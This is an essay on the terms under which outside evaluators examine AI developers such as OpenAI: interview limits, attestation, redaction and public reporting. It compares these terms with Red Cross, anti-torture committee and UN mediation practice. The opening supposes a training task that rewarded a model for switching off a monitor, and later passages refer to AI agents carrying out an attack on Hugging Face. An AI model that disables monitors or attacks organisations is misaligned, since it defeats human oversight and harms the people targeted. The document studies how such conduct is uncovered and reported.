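Suppose Apollo finds a training task that rewarded a model for switching off a monitor. Apollo can publish the conclusion that training encouraged subversion. OpenAI may redact the details of the task, and Apollo can then say that readers are missing the main evidence. Now suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team noticed the fault two months ago and carried on. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI agrees, the public learns it with the company's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for a dated record that proves the engineer's claim. Without one, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined to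 attest to a statement that mattered to Apollo's conclusions.

Readers should infer less from a refusal the more often OpenAI refuses to attest to harmless statements. Suppose that 20 of every 100 statements submitted are damaging, and that OpenAI refuses to attest to 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It would refuse 16 damaging statements and 8 harmless ones, so a refused statement would have a two-in-three chance of being damaging. If OpenAI instead refused half of the harmless ones, it would refuse 40 of them, and the chance would fall to 16 in 56, or about 29 per cent. A company can make its refusals less revealing by refusing more harmless statements. Apollo could counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined.

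Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and must go through the company to follow up on confidential matters. Apollo can suggest people to interview. If an employee OpenAI has not authorised approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer could not raise a concern with Apollo this way without her managers knowing. The list of approved employees makes candour less likely and adds little protection against error, because attestation alone would protect the company against careless or mistaken remarks.

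In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, which made such conversations look riskier. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* says OpenAI dismissed researchers for passing confidential information to METR. thezvi describes the stated reason more loosely, as sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety.

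Korbak, a former employee, wrote that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, also a former employee, wrote that in the week he left, he saw evaluators bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

These accounts could both be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that the company is breaking a promise. The public evidence does not show whether the three broke a rule, how serious any breach was, or whether OpenAI would have treated it differently if the information had gone to someone other than an evaluator. But remaining employees will notice that people who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs, and some will say less to Apollo as a result, even if the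 dismissals were fair. OpenAI could reduce that effect by telling staff in writing what they may share with embedded evaluators and promising not to punish them for sharing it.

### Rivals, payment and retaliation

Reuters reported that the companies were discussing two precautions against leaks. The developer's employees would watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols also provide for "cool off periods".

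Such a restriction makes sense for an individual who has just read a company's training code, but it would do much more harm if it applied to a whole organisation. Very few groups can do this work, and one that could work only with OpenAI would depend entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. It also could not compare companies, so the public would lose a way to tell whether a weakness is specific to one developer. METR worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, so the companies can evidently protect their secrets without restricting an entire organisation to one of them.

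Payment is the simplest of these terms. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside evaluators, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. A fee that doesn't depend on the results can't directly reward favorable ones, but a paid evaluator may still hope for another contract. A firm that a developer may want to buy has more at stake than a fee. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

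Evaluators have made the least visible progress on protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one says so. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This helps with disputes during the pilot, but Transluce's published terms include no promise that OpenAI will invite it back after a harsh report.

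Transluce's six-week assessment ends in January, and the two sides have not settled the details of the larger one that should follow, so OpenAI will probably know Transluce's findings before deciding how much access to offer next. If they agreed on minimum terms for the second assessment before the first ended, Transluce would have less to lose by being blunt.

### Separate reports for an overseer and the public

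Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and publish a version from which OpenAI can redact confidential information. This tiered reporting protects trade secrets, but someone other than the company's managers still sees all the findings, and the public gets a report written by the evaluator.

Publication terms matter most for internal models. An unreleased model ran most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator could not have told the public anything about that model and could have reported its findings only to the committee.

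The committee is a better recipient than the managers whose work is under review. Transluce describes it as independent, and its members could ask why OpenAI had refused an attestation or redacted a page. But it is part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, and its members may share the company's interest in avoiding a scandal. If they read a damning report and do nothing, the public will not find out.

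A government institute or regulator would be more independent of the company, but it could do little more than the committee if it had no power to act on the report. The evaluator should write the public version itself, whoever receives the full one, and should state how many serious findings it left out. After a fixed period, it should also state whether the overseer has responded to them. Publishing the number of omitted findings would reveal no secrets, and it would stop a company from presenting a short public summary as a clean result.

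### Technical protection for secrets

Evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them beforehand can train its model to answer them, and the score will then mean very little. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in the evaluation of commercial AI, treats confidentiality as a problem for both developers and evaluators and considers cryptographic and hardware-based solutions.

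One hardware approach uses a sealed area of a computer chip. The developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions, both encrypted, so that neither can read the other's material. The chip runs the test and releases only the result both sides agreed to release, such as the percentage of dangerous requests the model refused. It also produces a digital signature that shows which model and which test it ran. Both sides must trust the chip's maker, and someone still has to check that the tested model is the one the developer uses or sells.

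A simpler cryptographic method could have helped with the incomplete data in the Hugging Face investigation. Before an investigation begins, the developer calculates a short digital fingerprint of its entire set of records and gives that fingerprint to the evaluator. Changing or deleting even one record would change the fingerprint, so the evaluator can later check that the developer has handed over the same set. The evaluator can't tell whether the developer left something out before calculating the fingerprint.

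These methods suit a fixed test with a numerical answer. They would let an evaluator publish a score without seeing the model's inner workings, which removes one reason for redaction. They are much less useful for open-ended work, such as reading 1,000 transcripts to find out why agents attacked a company, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance what output to request. They also can't show whether managers ignored a warning. For such findings, the evaluator has to read records and talk to people, and the contract still determines how much of that information it can publish.

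## The Red Cross and torture inspectors: confidentiality with conditions

The contracts that AI evaluators negotiated in 2026 mostly cover what an evaluator may publish. They give less guidance on when it should speak out about a developer that ignores its findings. Since 1981, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners and tries to protect civilians in wars, has had published guidelines on when to speak out. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee has a similar rule, set by treaty. Both bodies need governments to let them into places where those governments may be mistreating people, and both normally keep their findings confidential.

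### The ICRC's four steps

The ICRC replaced its 1981 guidelines with a fuller version, *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005). When the ICRC learns that a government or armed group is breaking the laws of war, it can take four steps.

1. Confidential dialogue. The ICRC raises the violation with the people responsible for it, or with their superiors.
2. Quiet mobilisation of others. It approaches a third party with influence, usually another government, and shares confidential information only as far as it must. It does this only if it expects the third party to keep the matter private.
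3. A public statement on the quality of the dialogue. It announces that the talks are going badly or that its recommendations have met a poor response. It may mention the problem in general terms, but it does not describe the violations in detail or reveal what it recommended.
4. Public condemnation. It declares that a particular party has broken the law.

The ICRC begins privately because officials speak more candidly when they don't expect publicity, and because a reputation for discretion helps it reach the victims of this and later conflicts. It describes its confidentiality as "not, however, unconditional". Its silence depends on the authorities' commitment to take account of its recommendations. A government can read this condition before it lets delegates into its prisons, so it can't fairly complain later that the ICRC promised to stay silent whatever happened. This approach resembles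 the policy of publishing only problems that stay unfixed, which did best in the earlier example.

The third step is also meant to stop people from taking the ICRC's silence for approval.

For the fourth step, all of these conditions must hold:

- The violations are major, and they are repeated or likely to be repeated.
- Delegates have seen the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources have established that they took place and how extensive they are.
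- Confidential representations have failed to end the violations, and so has any attempt to mobilise others.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. The ICRC has to consider people's long-term interests as well as their immediate ones. It accepts that it has a greater responsibility when it witnesses very serious events that the public doesn't know about, but those are also the events a government will most resent it for revealing.

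Even when all four conditions hold, the ICRC only "reserves the right" to condemn. It sets no deadline and does not promise to act. This lets it judge each case individually, but a government that has ignored it for years may reasonably expect to continue doing so without being condemned.

Under a separate rule, the ICRC reserves the right to publish everything it has if a government discloses only the favourable reports. It also warns that its presence in a prison does not mean it approves of conditions there, and that the prison may have problems its report does not mention.

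### The appeal it did not make in 1942

The ICRC's most criticised silence came during the Second World War. *Dialogue with the past*, a 2002 address by Bugnion, then an ICRC director, says that senior ICRC officials had learned of the genocide of the Jews by the summer of 1942. At the time, the ICRC was considering a public appeal on the conduct of the war. The draft covered the bombing of civilians, the tightening blockade, the deportation and massacre of civilians, and prisoners of war who fell outside the 1929 Geneva Convention. This general appeal was much milder than a condemnation of Germany would have been, but the committee decided on 14 October not to issue it.

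Members who supported the appeal admitted that it would probably change nothing. Others feared that it would endanger the ICRC's work for prisoners of war. The Swiss government also opposed the appeal, and Philipp Etter, a member of both the government and the committee, helped to defeat it. The ICRC was under pressure from its own country as well as from the one it was dealing with, and a government AI institute also risks facing pressure from both sides.

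Private work achieved little for people in the concentration camps until the war was nearly over. Farré (2012) reports in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)* that the ICRC asked Germany in September 1942 to let foreign detainees receive letters and parcels, without success. In January 1943 Germany allowed parcels for foreign detainees whose names and camps the ICRC knew, and the ICRC sent a few hundred, mostly to Norwegians. It sent about 751,000 parcels to deportees during the war, many of them in early 1945, when it had American supplies and Allied trucks. Soldiers from the Western Allies received more than 24 million parcels through the ICRC. Bugnion adds that a few delegates in countries allied with Germany, such as Hungary and Romania, saved some people from deportation.

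Nobody can show what effect the appeal would have had. The historian Jean-Claude Favez, whom the ICRC invited to study its archives, concluded that the ICRC should have spoken out. JTA's *Red Cross Admits Failing to Save Jews During War* reports that ICRC official Moreillon disagreed that an appeal would have helped, but conceded that the ICRC had not looked for every possible way to protect the victims.

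Bugnion criticises the ICRC even more for the timidity of its private representations than for its public silence. Its leaders sent no protest to Hitler or Himmler and did not go to Berlin to make one. They left most of the work to delegations and did not take the matter up at a high level until the summer and autumn of 1944. An organisation that engages privately can easily persuade itself that it is pressing hard when it is only writing letters.

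The silence also protected people other than those being murdered, because the ICRC had valuable access to prisoners of war and almost none to the Jews in the camps. In deciding whether to publicize a single finding, it was therefore weighing future access to one group against harm to another. The fourth condition of the present guidelines would at least require the ICRC to ask whether publicity was in the interest of the deportees, who had very little ICRC help to lose.

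### Myanmar

The ICRC had already left Myanmar once over the terms of access. In May 1994 it asked to see political prisoners, and in March 1995 the military government replied with an offer that ignored the ICRC's usual procedures. Reuters' *Red Cross shuts office in Burma out of frustration* (1995) reports that the ICRC then closed its Rangoon office. Four years later it was visiting prisoners in the country, so refusing the offer had not shut it out permanently.

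Between 1999 and 2005, ICRC delegates visited prisons and labour camps, helped civilians in conflict areas and supplied hospitals. An ICRC official later said that this dialogue had produced "some important results", but did not list them. The dialogue had not stopped the army from taking thousands of convicts every year to carry its supplies through war zones. Many of the convicts became exhausted and malnourished, and soldiers murdered some of them.

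In late 2005 an organisation linked to the government insisted on accompanying the delegates. The ICRC interviews prisoners in private, so it suspended its visits. According to *Myanmar*, the chapter on the country in the ICRC's annual report for 2007, the ICRC gave the authorities two summary reports in 2006 and received no response. In March 2007 it took the third step and announced that it could not restore a meaningful dialogue. It took the fourth step on 29 June. The ICRC's *Myanmar* (2007) accused the government of major and repeated violations against prisoners and against civilians near the Thai border, including murder and the destruction of food supplies.

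All four conditions seem to have held. Delegates had witnessed abuses and interviewed thousands of people, and the government would not discuss the matter. But most of the evidence dated from 2000 to 2005. The ICRC had waited 18 months after losing access, and by then it could say much less about what was happening in the prisons.

The denunciation brought no visible improvement. The government accused the ICRC of violating its own principles and eroding mutual trust. When the government arrested thousands of protesters that autumn, the ICRC could not reach it, according to JURIST's *Red Cross calls for access to Myanmar detainees* (2007). The ICRC visited no detainees in 2007 and closed three field offices, although it still helped 642 prisoners receive family visits.

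The visits had stopped long before the publicity, so publicity didn't cause their loss. It didn't obviously bring them back either. AP's *Red Cross to resume visits to Myanmar detainees* (2013) reports that the visits resumed in January 2013, after an elected government had replaced the junta in 2011. Shortly beforehand, The Irrawaddy quoted an ICRC representative who did not know the government's exact reasons for allowing them but connected those reasons with the country's opening up. The ICRC saw 20,918 detainees there in 2013.

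The case therefore shows that a public condemnation need not permanently end a relationship, but it doesn't show whether condemning a government that was still allowing visits would have done as little damage.

### The leaked report on Iraq

Between 31 March and 24 October 2003, the ICRC made 29 visits to 14 places of detention run by the American-led coalition in Iraq (ICRC, 2004). It complained repeatedly, in person and in writing, and in February 2004 it gave the coalition's leaders a confidential summary. The Wall Street Journal published long excerpts on 7 May without the ICRC's consent.

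The ICRC's director of operations, Pierre Krähenbühl, defended the private approach at a press conference that day. In the ICRC's *Iraq* (2004), he said later visits had found signs that some material conditions had improved. But the ill-treatment was part of a "broader pattern", and some of it was "tantamount to torture". He said the ICRC might have taken other measures if it had not believed its visits made a difference.

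Under that reasoning, the coalition's progress on food and water gave the ICRC a reason to stay silent about interrogators abusing prisoners, even if the abuse continued. Conditional confidentiality works only if the condition applies to the serious finding, so a developer that fixes ten small faults but not the dangerous one has not met it.

The private complaints also affected access. *Officer Says Army Tried to Curb Red Cross Visits to Prison* (Jehl and Schmitt, 2004) reports that delegates saw abuses during two unannounced inspections of a cellblock at Abu Ghraib prison in October 2003. The ICRC complained in writing on 6 November, and the Army replied that inspectors should make appointments before visiting the cellblock. An inspected party may react badly to being caught even if the public never finds out.

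The leak's own effect is hard to measure, because the Pentagon began its investigation after a soldier came forward in January 2004, and photographs of the abuse had caused a scandal before the newspaper printed the ICRC's report. But the leak did show the public that the ICRC had been warning the coalition for months, which made it much harder to present the abuse as a surprise.

The ICRC feared that governments elsewhere would close their prisons to it. It had much to lose, having visited 469,648 detainees in about 80 countries in 2003. It was still operating in more than 80 countries in 2015, so no general collapse followed, though that count covers all its work, not just prison visits. Governments may also forgive a leak more readily than a report the ICRC chose to publish.

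### MSF and the duty to speak

The ICRC's wartime silence helped inspire a different kind of humanitarian organisation. Bernard Kouchner, a co-founder of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), repeatedly cited that silence as an influence on his work, and Farré explains that Kouchner's movement wanted the media to scrutinise aid work. MSF treats bearing witness as part of its job, alongside medicine, and can speak publicly without first completing a fixed series of private steps.

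In 1985 the Ethiopian government was forcibly moving famine victims from the north to the south. MSF's French section said publicly that aid was helping the government do this. In response, the government expelled the section, while other aid agencies stayed.

MSF gave up access it was still using, whereas the ICRC had already lost its prison visits when it condemned Myanmar. MSF's patients in Ethiopia lost their doctors as a result of its warning. But MSF believed its presence was contributing to the harm, and in that case staying may do little good, or even more harm than good. An AI evaluator should consider the same possibility if a developer is using the evaluator's name to reassure customers about a product the evaluator thinks is unsafe.

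### The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) has a stronger right of entry than the ICRC usually has. States that join the European convention against torture must admit the CPT to their prisons, police stations and other places of detention. Its report to the government stays confidential unless the government agrees to publish it.

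Article 10(2) of the convention, quoted in CPT's *Public statements*, allows an exception to confidentiality when a state "fails to co-operate or refuses to improve the situation" in line with the committee's recommendations. After giving the state an opportunity to reply, the committee may make a public statement if two-thirds of its members agree.

The committee made 11 such statements between 1992 and 2024, about six states.

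| State | Public statements | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1992, 1996 | Still receiving visits in 2024 |
| Russia | 2001, 2003, 2007, 2019 | Visits continued until 2021 and stopped after the invasion of Ukraine |
| Greece | 2011 | Part of the committee's work on immigration detention in 2025 |
| Bulgaria | 2015, 2021 | A visit in 2024 and talks with ministers in 2025 |
| Belgium | 2017 | Part of the committee's work on immigration detention in 2025 |
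| Azerbaijan | 2024 | Was already refusing to cooperate |

By September 2024 the committee had made 526 visits (Council of Europe, 2024) and about one public statement for every 48 visits. Governments had allowed it to publish most of its reports, and 477 were public. Some states, including Ukraine, have agreed to automatic publication.

Russia accounts for about half of the missing reports. Soha's *Nga rút khỏi Công ước chống tra tấn* (2026) cites a Council of Europe statement that the committee made 30 visits there up to 2021 and Russia allowed publication of only four reports. Outsiders can draw a fairly strong conclusion from Russia's refusals because they know how many visits took place and how rarely other states refuse. They can't do this with AI assessments that allow silent exits.

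The committee has usually kept its access to a state after naming it publicly. Russia continued to admit it for two decades after the first statement, and ten of its visits between 2000 and 2017 were to the North Caucasus, including Chechnya. Access ended in 2022, when Russia was also leaving the Council of Europe over the war. *Русия се оттегля от Европейската конвенция против изтезанията* (Елисашвили, 2026) reports that Russia gave notice in October 2025 and that its withdrawal from the convention took effect on 1 November 2026. Russian officials complained of discrimination in the Council's appointments and did not include the public statements among their stated reasons for withdrawing.

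Continued access does not necessarily mean better treatment. Three of the six states received more than one statement, which suggests the first did not solve the problem. Nova's *Съветът на Европа предупреди в годишен доклад за пренаселеност на затворите* (2026) reports that during the 2024 visit to Bulgaria, migrants at one detention centre complained of violence by guards, and that the committee found overcrowding and poor conditions in the centres it inspected. Bulgaria might have done worse without the two statements, but the record of visits can't show whether it would have.

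The committee's public statement on Azerbaijan cited the country's "outright refusal" to cooperate (Civic Solidarity, *Anti-torture Committee (CPT) issues public statement on Azerbaijan*), and the committee also published the full report of a 2022 visit. Hajizada (2024), in *Commentary by Aykhan Hajizada, Spokesperson of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, called this unprecedented and objected that the convention required his country's consent. Article 10(2) permits a public statement "on the matter", and the two sides evidently disagreed about how much that covers. An evaluator's contract should specify whether, if cooperation breaks down, the evaluator may publish its findings or only the fact of the breakdown.

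### What AI evaluators can borrow

The ICRC's third step, a public statement that cooperation has failed, is the easiest for AI evaluators to adopt. Apollo came close to it when it complained about the scope of its work at OpenAI. A contract could specify that such statements don't breach confidentiality.

The ICRC's rule against selective quotation would also be useful in disputes like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google cited AISI's testing. Under a similar rule, if a developer cited an evaluation to defend itself, the evaluator could publish the rest of its findings, except details that would help an attacker. Developers would then have to be more careful about mentioning evaluations in their publicity.

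The four conditions need some changes for AI evaluators. One ICRC condition is that violations are repeated or likely to be repeated, but a single release of a very dangerous model could do irreversible harm. The condition of direct or verified knowledge will be harder to meet for findings about a company than for findings about a model. An evaluator should take "the people affected" to mean the public, not the evaluator itself, and should give weight to keeping its own access only as far as that access protects the public.

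The ICRC has a better case for silence than an AI evaluator does. Its delegates bring prisoners medical care and news from their families, and may be the only outsiders a prisoner meets. If a government expels the delegates, prisoners suffer immediately, and some may face reprisals for having talked. If a developer cuts off an evaluator, the public loses information and some problems may go unfixed, but nobody loses medical care. The ICRC must also consider how dozens of other governments will react, while an evaluator deals with a handful of companies.

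Evaluators have a weaker position in other respects. The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC a mandate that nearly every state has accepted, including a right to interview prisoners privately in wars between states. The CPT has its own convention. These treaties don't guarantee entry, as Myanmar and Russia showed, but a government that refuses has to defend its refusal against a commitment it made publicly. AISI, CAISI and METR have no treaty behind them, and a developer can decline to invite them back without giving a reason.

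The ICRC also has unusual protection from having to give evidence in court. In 1999 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that a former ICRC employee could not testify about what he had learned in his work. The International Criminal Court later wrote the privilege into its rules and gave it to no other organisation. The ICRC (2016) reports that by April 2015 it had legal privileges and immunities in 103 countries, many of which explicitly exempted it from giving evidence. The privilege applies even to leaked documents, so a court bound by it could not admit the report on Iraq as evidence merely because a newspaper had printed it.

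The tribunal for Rwanda noted that this protection "does not open the floodgates in respect of other organizations". AI evaluators have no similar protection. A court may order an evaluator to produce its notes if an injured customer sues a developer, and a legislature may summon its staff to answer questions. This lack of protection gives developers another reason to limit what evaluators can see and whom they can interview. It also means an evaluator should never promise an employee complete confidentiality. The evaluator can promise not to volunteer what the employee says, but should explain before the interview that a court could still demand it.

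## Public and private methods in mediation and good offices

The Red Cross and torture inspectors use private talks to change how one government treats people. Mediators use them to help two or more parties reach an agreement, and have even more reason to keep their criticism private. An AI evaluator that carries messages between a developer and a government plays a role similar to a mediator's. One that tests a developer's safeguards has a different job, so mediators' rules on publicity only partly suit it.

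### What each role requires in public

A third party that provides good offices helps the two sides talk, for instance by passing on messages or lending a building. It need not say anything in public and might not even confirm that the talks exist. A mediator also helps the sides work out terms. It must tell the parties which laws and principles guide it, but it can keep the talks confidential. A ceasefire monitor judges whether each side has kept its promises. It has the strongest need to publish, because its rulings put little pressure on anyone if only the guilty party hears them.

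The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) distinguishes impartiality from neutrality. An impartial mediator treats the parties fairly and has no material interest in the outcome. But UN mediators aren't neutral about everything, because they must uphold certain universal principles. For example, they can't endorse a peace agreement that grants an amnesty for genocide or war crimes, even if both sides want the amnesty.

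The United Nations advises mediators to "minimize public criticism of the parties as much as possible", speak frankly in private, and keep their distance from punishments that others impose. Mediation depends on consent, and a party that feels condemned can walk out. The guidance suggests that mediators may also be right to withdraw if the parties are negotiating in bad faith, if the likely settlement would break international law, or if outsiders are manipulating the talks.

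It also recommends a single lead mediator, partly to stop the parties from seeking out whichever mediator suits them best. AI developers can seek out favorable evaluators in the same way.

### A formal warning held in reserve

In 1992, European and North American governments created the post of High Commissioner on National Minorities, now part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to stop ethnic tensions from turning into wars. The Netherlands had to make concessions to win support for the post, according to Ghebali (2026) in *The High Commissioner on National Minorities after 15 Years*. Even the title was a compromise, using "on" national minorities instead of "for" because governments wanted someone to prevent conflicts, not a human rights watchdog.

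The mandate, reproduced in the OSCE's *CSCE High Commissioner on National Minorities*, requires the High Commissioner to work in confidence and bars the office from taking up violations against individuals. The High Commissioner visits a country, talks to the government and to minority groups, and sends strictly confidential reports to the OSCE's chair. According to an OSCE leaflet, confidentiality is partly meant to keep governments from feeling stigmatised. In 1993, the first High Commissioner, Max van der Stoel, wrote to the governments of Estonia and Latvia to recommend easier routes to citizenship for their Russian-speaking residents.

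The mandate also provides for several kinds of escalation:

- The High Commissioner may issue a formal early warning if there is a risk of conflict. The chair must pass it promptly to all the member governments and put it on the agenda of their next meeting.
- The High Commissioner must inform those governments if a situation is escalating into a conflict, or if the High Commissioner can do nothing more.
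- The High Commissioner must also inform them if a state refuses entry or free movement.
- When the High Commissioner's involvement in an issue ends, the chair has a month to consult the state concerned. The final report then goes to all the governments, with any comments.

These steps inform governments, not the public, although a warning sent to dozens of governments is unlikely to stay secret. They are still firmer than the Red Cross's rules in one respect, because the High Commissioner has a duty to report a refusal of entry, while the Red Cross only reserves the right to condemn. That duty depends on whether the state let the High Commissioner in, which is easier to judge than whether cooperation has failed. An AI evaluator could accept a similar duty to report when a developer refuses access it had promised.

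OSCE records show only two formal early warnings, on what is now North Macedonia in 1999 and on Kyrgyzstan in 2010. The warning on Kyrgyzstan came after killings had already begun in the city of Osh. Such a rare warning gets attention, but officials who wait until they are sure it is justified may issue it too late to prevent violence.

The success of the private work is difficult to judge. Estonia and Latvia eased their citizenship rules, but both also wanted to join the European Union, which gave them another reason to do so. Elsewhere, success would mean that a war did not happen, and nobody can count how many were prevented.

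### Counting violations in Sri Lanka

In February 2002 Norway brokered a ceasefire between the Sri Lankan government and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), a rebel group that wanted a separate state. Unarmed monitors from five Nordic countries made up the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission, which ruled on complaints that local committees couldn't settle. It averaged about 45 monitors and had no power to enforce its rulings.

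*Pawns of Peace* (Sørbø, Goodhand and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation commissioned by Norway's aid agency, reports that people filed 13,026 complaints. The mission ruled that 4,173 were violations, and blamed the LTTE for 3,827 (92 per cent) and the government for 346 (8 per cent). Child recruitment made up 46 per cent of the LTTE's violations.

These numbers gave outsiders an independent record of which promises each side was breaking. But the forced recruitment of one child and the bombing of a town each count as one violation. The numbers also cover abuses that villagers could report much better than they cover large military operations. The monitors rarely patrolled at night, couldn't enter some important sites and watched the LTTE's main stronghold from government territory. In much of the second half of the mission, the parties stopped bothering to report incidents, so complaints fell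 even as the violence grew worse. If AISI published a count of each developer's unrepaired weaknesses, it would need to group them by severity, or a company with ten trivial faults would look worse than a company with one dangerous fault.

The mission lost access twice, and neither loss seems to have been a punishment for publishing the counts. In October 2003 Sri Lanka expelled the mission's head, Tryggve Tellefsen, over private messages and a leaked document rather than a public ruling. The navy had told the monitors about a suspected LTTE supply ship. The monitors then asked the LTTE whether it had a ship in the area, and the ship turned round and vanished. The press had also obtained Tellefsen's proposal to give the LTTE's naval wing an area for live firing.

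The larger loss came in 2006, after the European Union banned the LTTE as a terrorist organisation. The LTTE would no longer accept monitors from EU countries, so the Swedes, Danes and Finns, who made up most of the staff and included the mission's head, had to leave. The LTTE had been the subject of nine-tenths of the mission's rulings for years without refusing these monitors. As with the American request to withhold models from AISI, a decision by a government outside the relationship damaged access more than the published findings had.

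The mission also criticised the government. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *SLMM report exposes Sri Lankan military’s complicity in violence and murder* (2006), a report that the mission prepared for peace talks pointed to the military's involvement in the violence. The outlet is strongly partisan, and the article's headline is harsher than its summary of the report.

Norway mediated, led the monitoring mission and gave aid. Sørbø and colleagues found that these roles were hard to combine. The Norwegian embassy had to keep its distance from the monitors, and one of the mediators called the mission's handling of the naval dispute "disastrous". Even a correct ruling against one side could make the next round of talks harder.

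But monitors could sometimes make peace locally. In 2003, government troops surrounded LTTE fighters north of Trincomalee. The fighters threatened to kill themselves, the army threatened to attack, and the LTTE threatened to send reinforcements. The monitors arrived and negotiated a way out. They could do this because they were in the area and both sides still accepted them. This is a reason to protect monitors' access that isn't reflected in the violation counts.

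Norway also stayed silent for too long about the failure of its mediation. Its envoy, Erik Solheim, had said in 2001 that Norway would stop if it became convinced that either side was using the talks to fool the world. By late 2006 there was no longer a real peace process. Norway told the parties that it would take no more initiatives, but it did not clearly explain its new role to the public. It remained the official mediator until the Sri Lankan government asked it to stop in April 2009, shortly before the army defeated the LTTE.

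The evaluators doubted that Norway's earlier withdrawal would have changed the war much, but they thought it would have made clear to everyone that the talks were dead, at a time when both sides were using Norway's presence to deflect pressure. They recommended that mediators keep the right to speak out against malpractice and to defend themselves. Norway rarely answered false stories about itself in the Sri Lankan press, and approval of its role fell from more than half of those polled to about 10 per cent.

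### A name the UN removed

The UN Secretary-General's annual report on children in armed conflict lists governments and armed groups that have seriously violated children's rights. The June 2016 report listed the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2016), the report attributed 60 per cent of child deaths in the conflict to the coalition.

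Within days, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took the coalition off the list pending a joint review of the cases with the coalition. The Wire's *UN Chief Lambasts Unacceptable Saudi Pressure After Yemen Coalition Blacklisting* (2016) carried a Reuters report that Saudi Arabia had threatened to cut its funding of UN programmes. Saudi Arabia denied making threats.

Ban then told reporters that the removal was "one of the most painful and difficult decisions" he had had to make (United Nations, *UN / Ban Ki-moon*, 2016). He said he had considered the prospect that millions of other children would suffer if, as had been suggested to him, countries withdrew their money. He also said it was unacceptable for member states to exert undue pressure.

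Like the Red Cross in 1942, Ban held back public criticism over one group of victims to protect his organisation's work for others, but he told the public about this trade-off at the time. The public could see that he had removed the coalition from the list because of money, not because the evidence had changed. The United Nations' *Content of report on conflict-affected children 'will not change,' asserts Ban* (2016) stated that the report's text would not change.

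The disclosure was more useful than the footnote about future access in METR's and Redwood's report on OpenAI, because readers knew the UN had deleted one name from one list. Saudi Arabia also probably got more bad publicity than it would have if it had put up with the listing.

But Ban still gave in. Other governments learned that a threat to funding could get a name removed, and they may think that is worth the embarrassment of having the threat exposed. Ban kept pressing the issue afterwards. Nichols reported for Reuters that he asked the Saudi foreign minister the following month what the coalition was doing to prevent the killing of children. Dawn quoted Ban as still having "very strong concerns". The UN put the coalition back on the list in 2017, in a new section for parties that were taking steps to protect children, and took it off again in 2020.

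Ban disclosed the threat after he had yielded to it. An evaluator could instead commit in advance to publishing any attempt to make access or funding depend on a finding. A developer that knew a threat would become public would have less reason to make one.

### A resignation as a public statement

Kofi Annan, Ban's predecessor, became the joint UN and Arab League envoy for Syria in February 2012. He drew up a six-point peace plan, and a ceasefire began in April but soon collapsed. On 2 August he announced that he would leave at the end of the month.

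He told reporters in Geneva that he had not received the support the task deserved. He blamed the Syrian government's refusal to carry out the plan, the opposition's growing violence and the divisions in the Security Council, whose members were accusing each other when Syrians needed action. He said that without serious and united international pressure, neither he nor anyone else could compel the two sides to begin a political process. He also wrote in the Financial Times that President Bashar al-Assad would have to leave office.

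Annan could hardly have written that while he still needed Assad to meet him. Resigning ended his access but left him free to criticise everyone involved, including the governments that had appointed him. The UN kept its access because Lakhdar Brahimi took over as envoy. A critical resignation can therefore do less harm to an institution than the same criticism might do if the institution made it.

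Annan's resignation didn't unite the Security Council, and the war went on for more than 12 years. Brahimi resigned in turn in 2014. An envoy can resign in protest only once, and few people would have paid attention if Annan had not been a former Secretary-General. A little-known researcher who left an AI company's embedded assessment in protest would get less coverage and, under most of the contracts that developers have offered, couldn't reveal the evidence. But saying publicly that they had left early, with a sentence on why, would tell readers more than leaving silently.

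### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2002) uses game theory to argue that a mediator with no stake in a dispute has a reason to lie, and that the parties know it. This challenges the usual assumption that such a mediator is best. The working paper became a journal article the next year.

Suppose one country, the holder, controls 60 per cent of a disputed territory, and another, the challenger, wants more of it. In a war, the holder would have a 40 per cent chance of winning the whole territory, and the fighting would cost it the equivalent of 30 per cent of the territory's value. The holder doesn't know what a war would cost the challenger, but thinks any cost between zero and 40 per cent of the territory's value is equally likely. If the challenger's cost is below 20 per cent, it would rather fight than leave things as they are.

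The holder now has to decide how much to keep and how much to offer. If it keeps more, it gains more from a peaceful deal but runs a greater risk of war. With no outside help, its best choice is to keep 45 per cent, which carries a 12.5 per cent risk of war.

A mediator then arrives with information about whether the challenger is willing to fight. The information is right 60 per cent of the time. A holder that believes the mediator will keep about 42 per cent when told that the challenger is willing to fight, and 50 per cent when told that it isn't. The following risks of war come from putting the values in Kydd's diagrams into his formulas.

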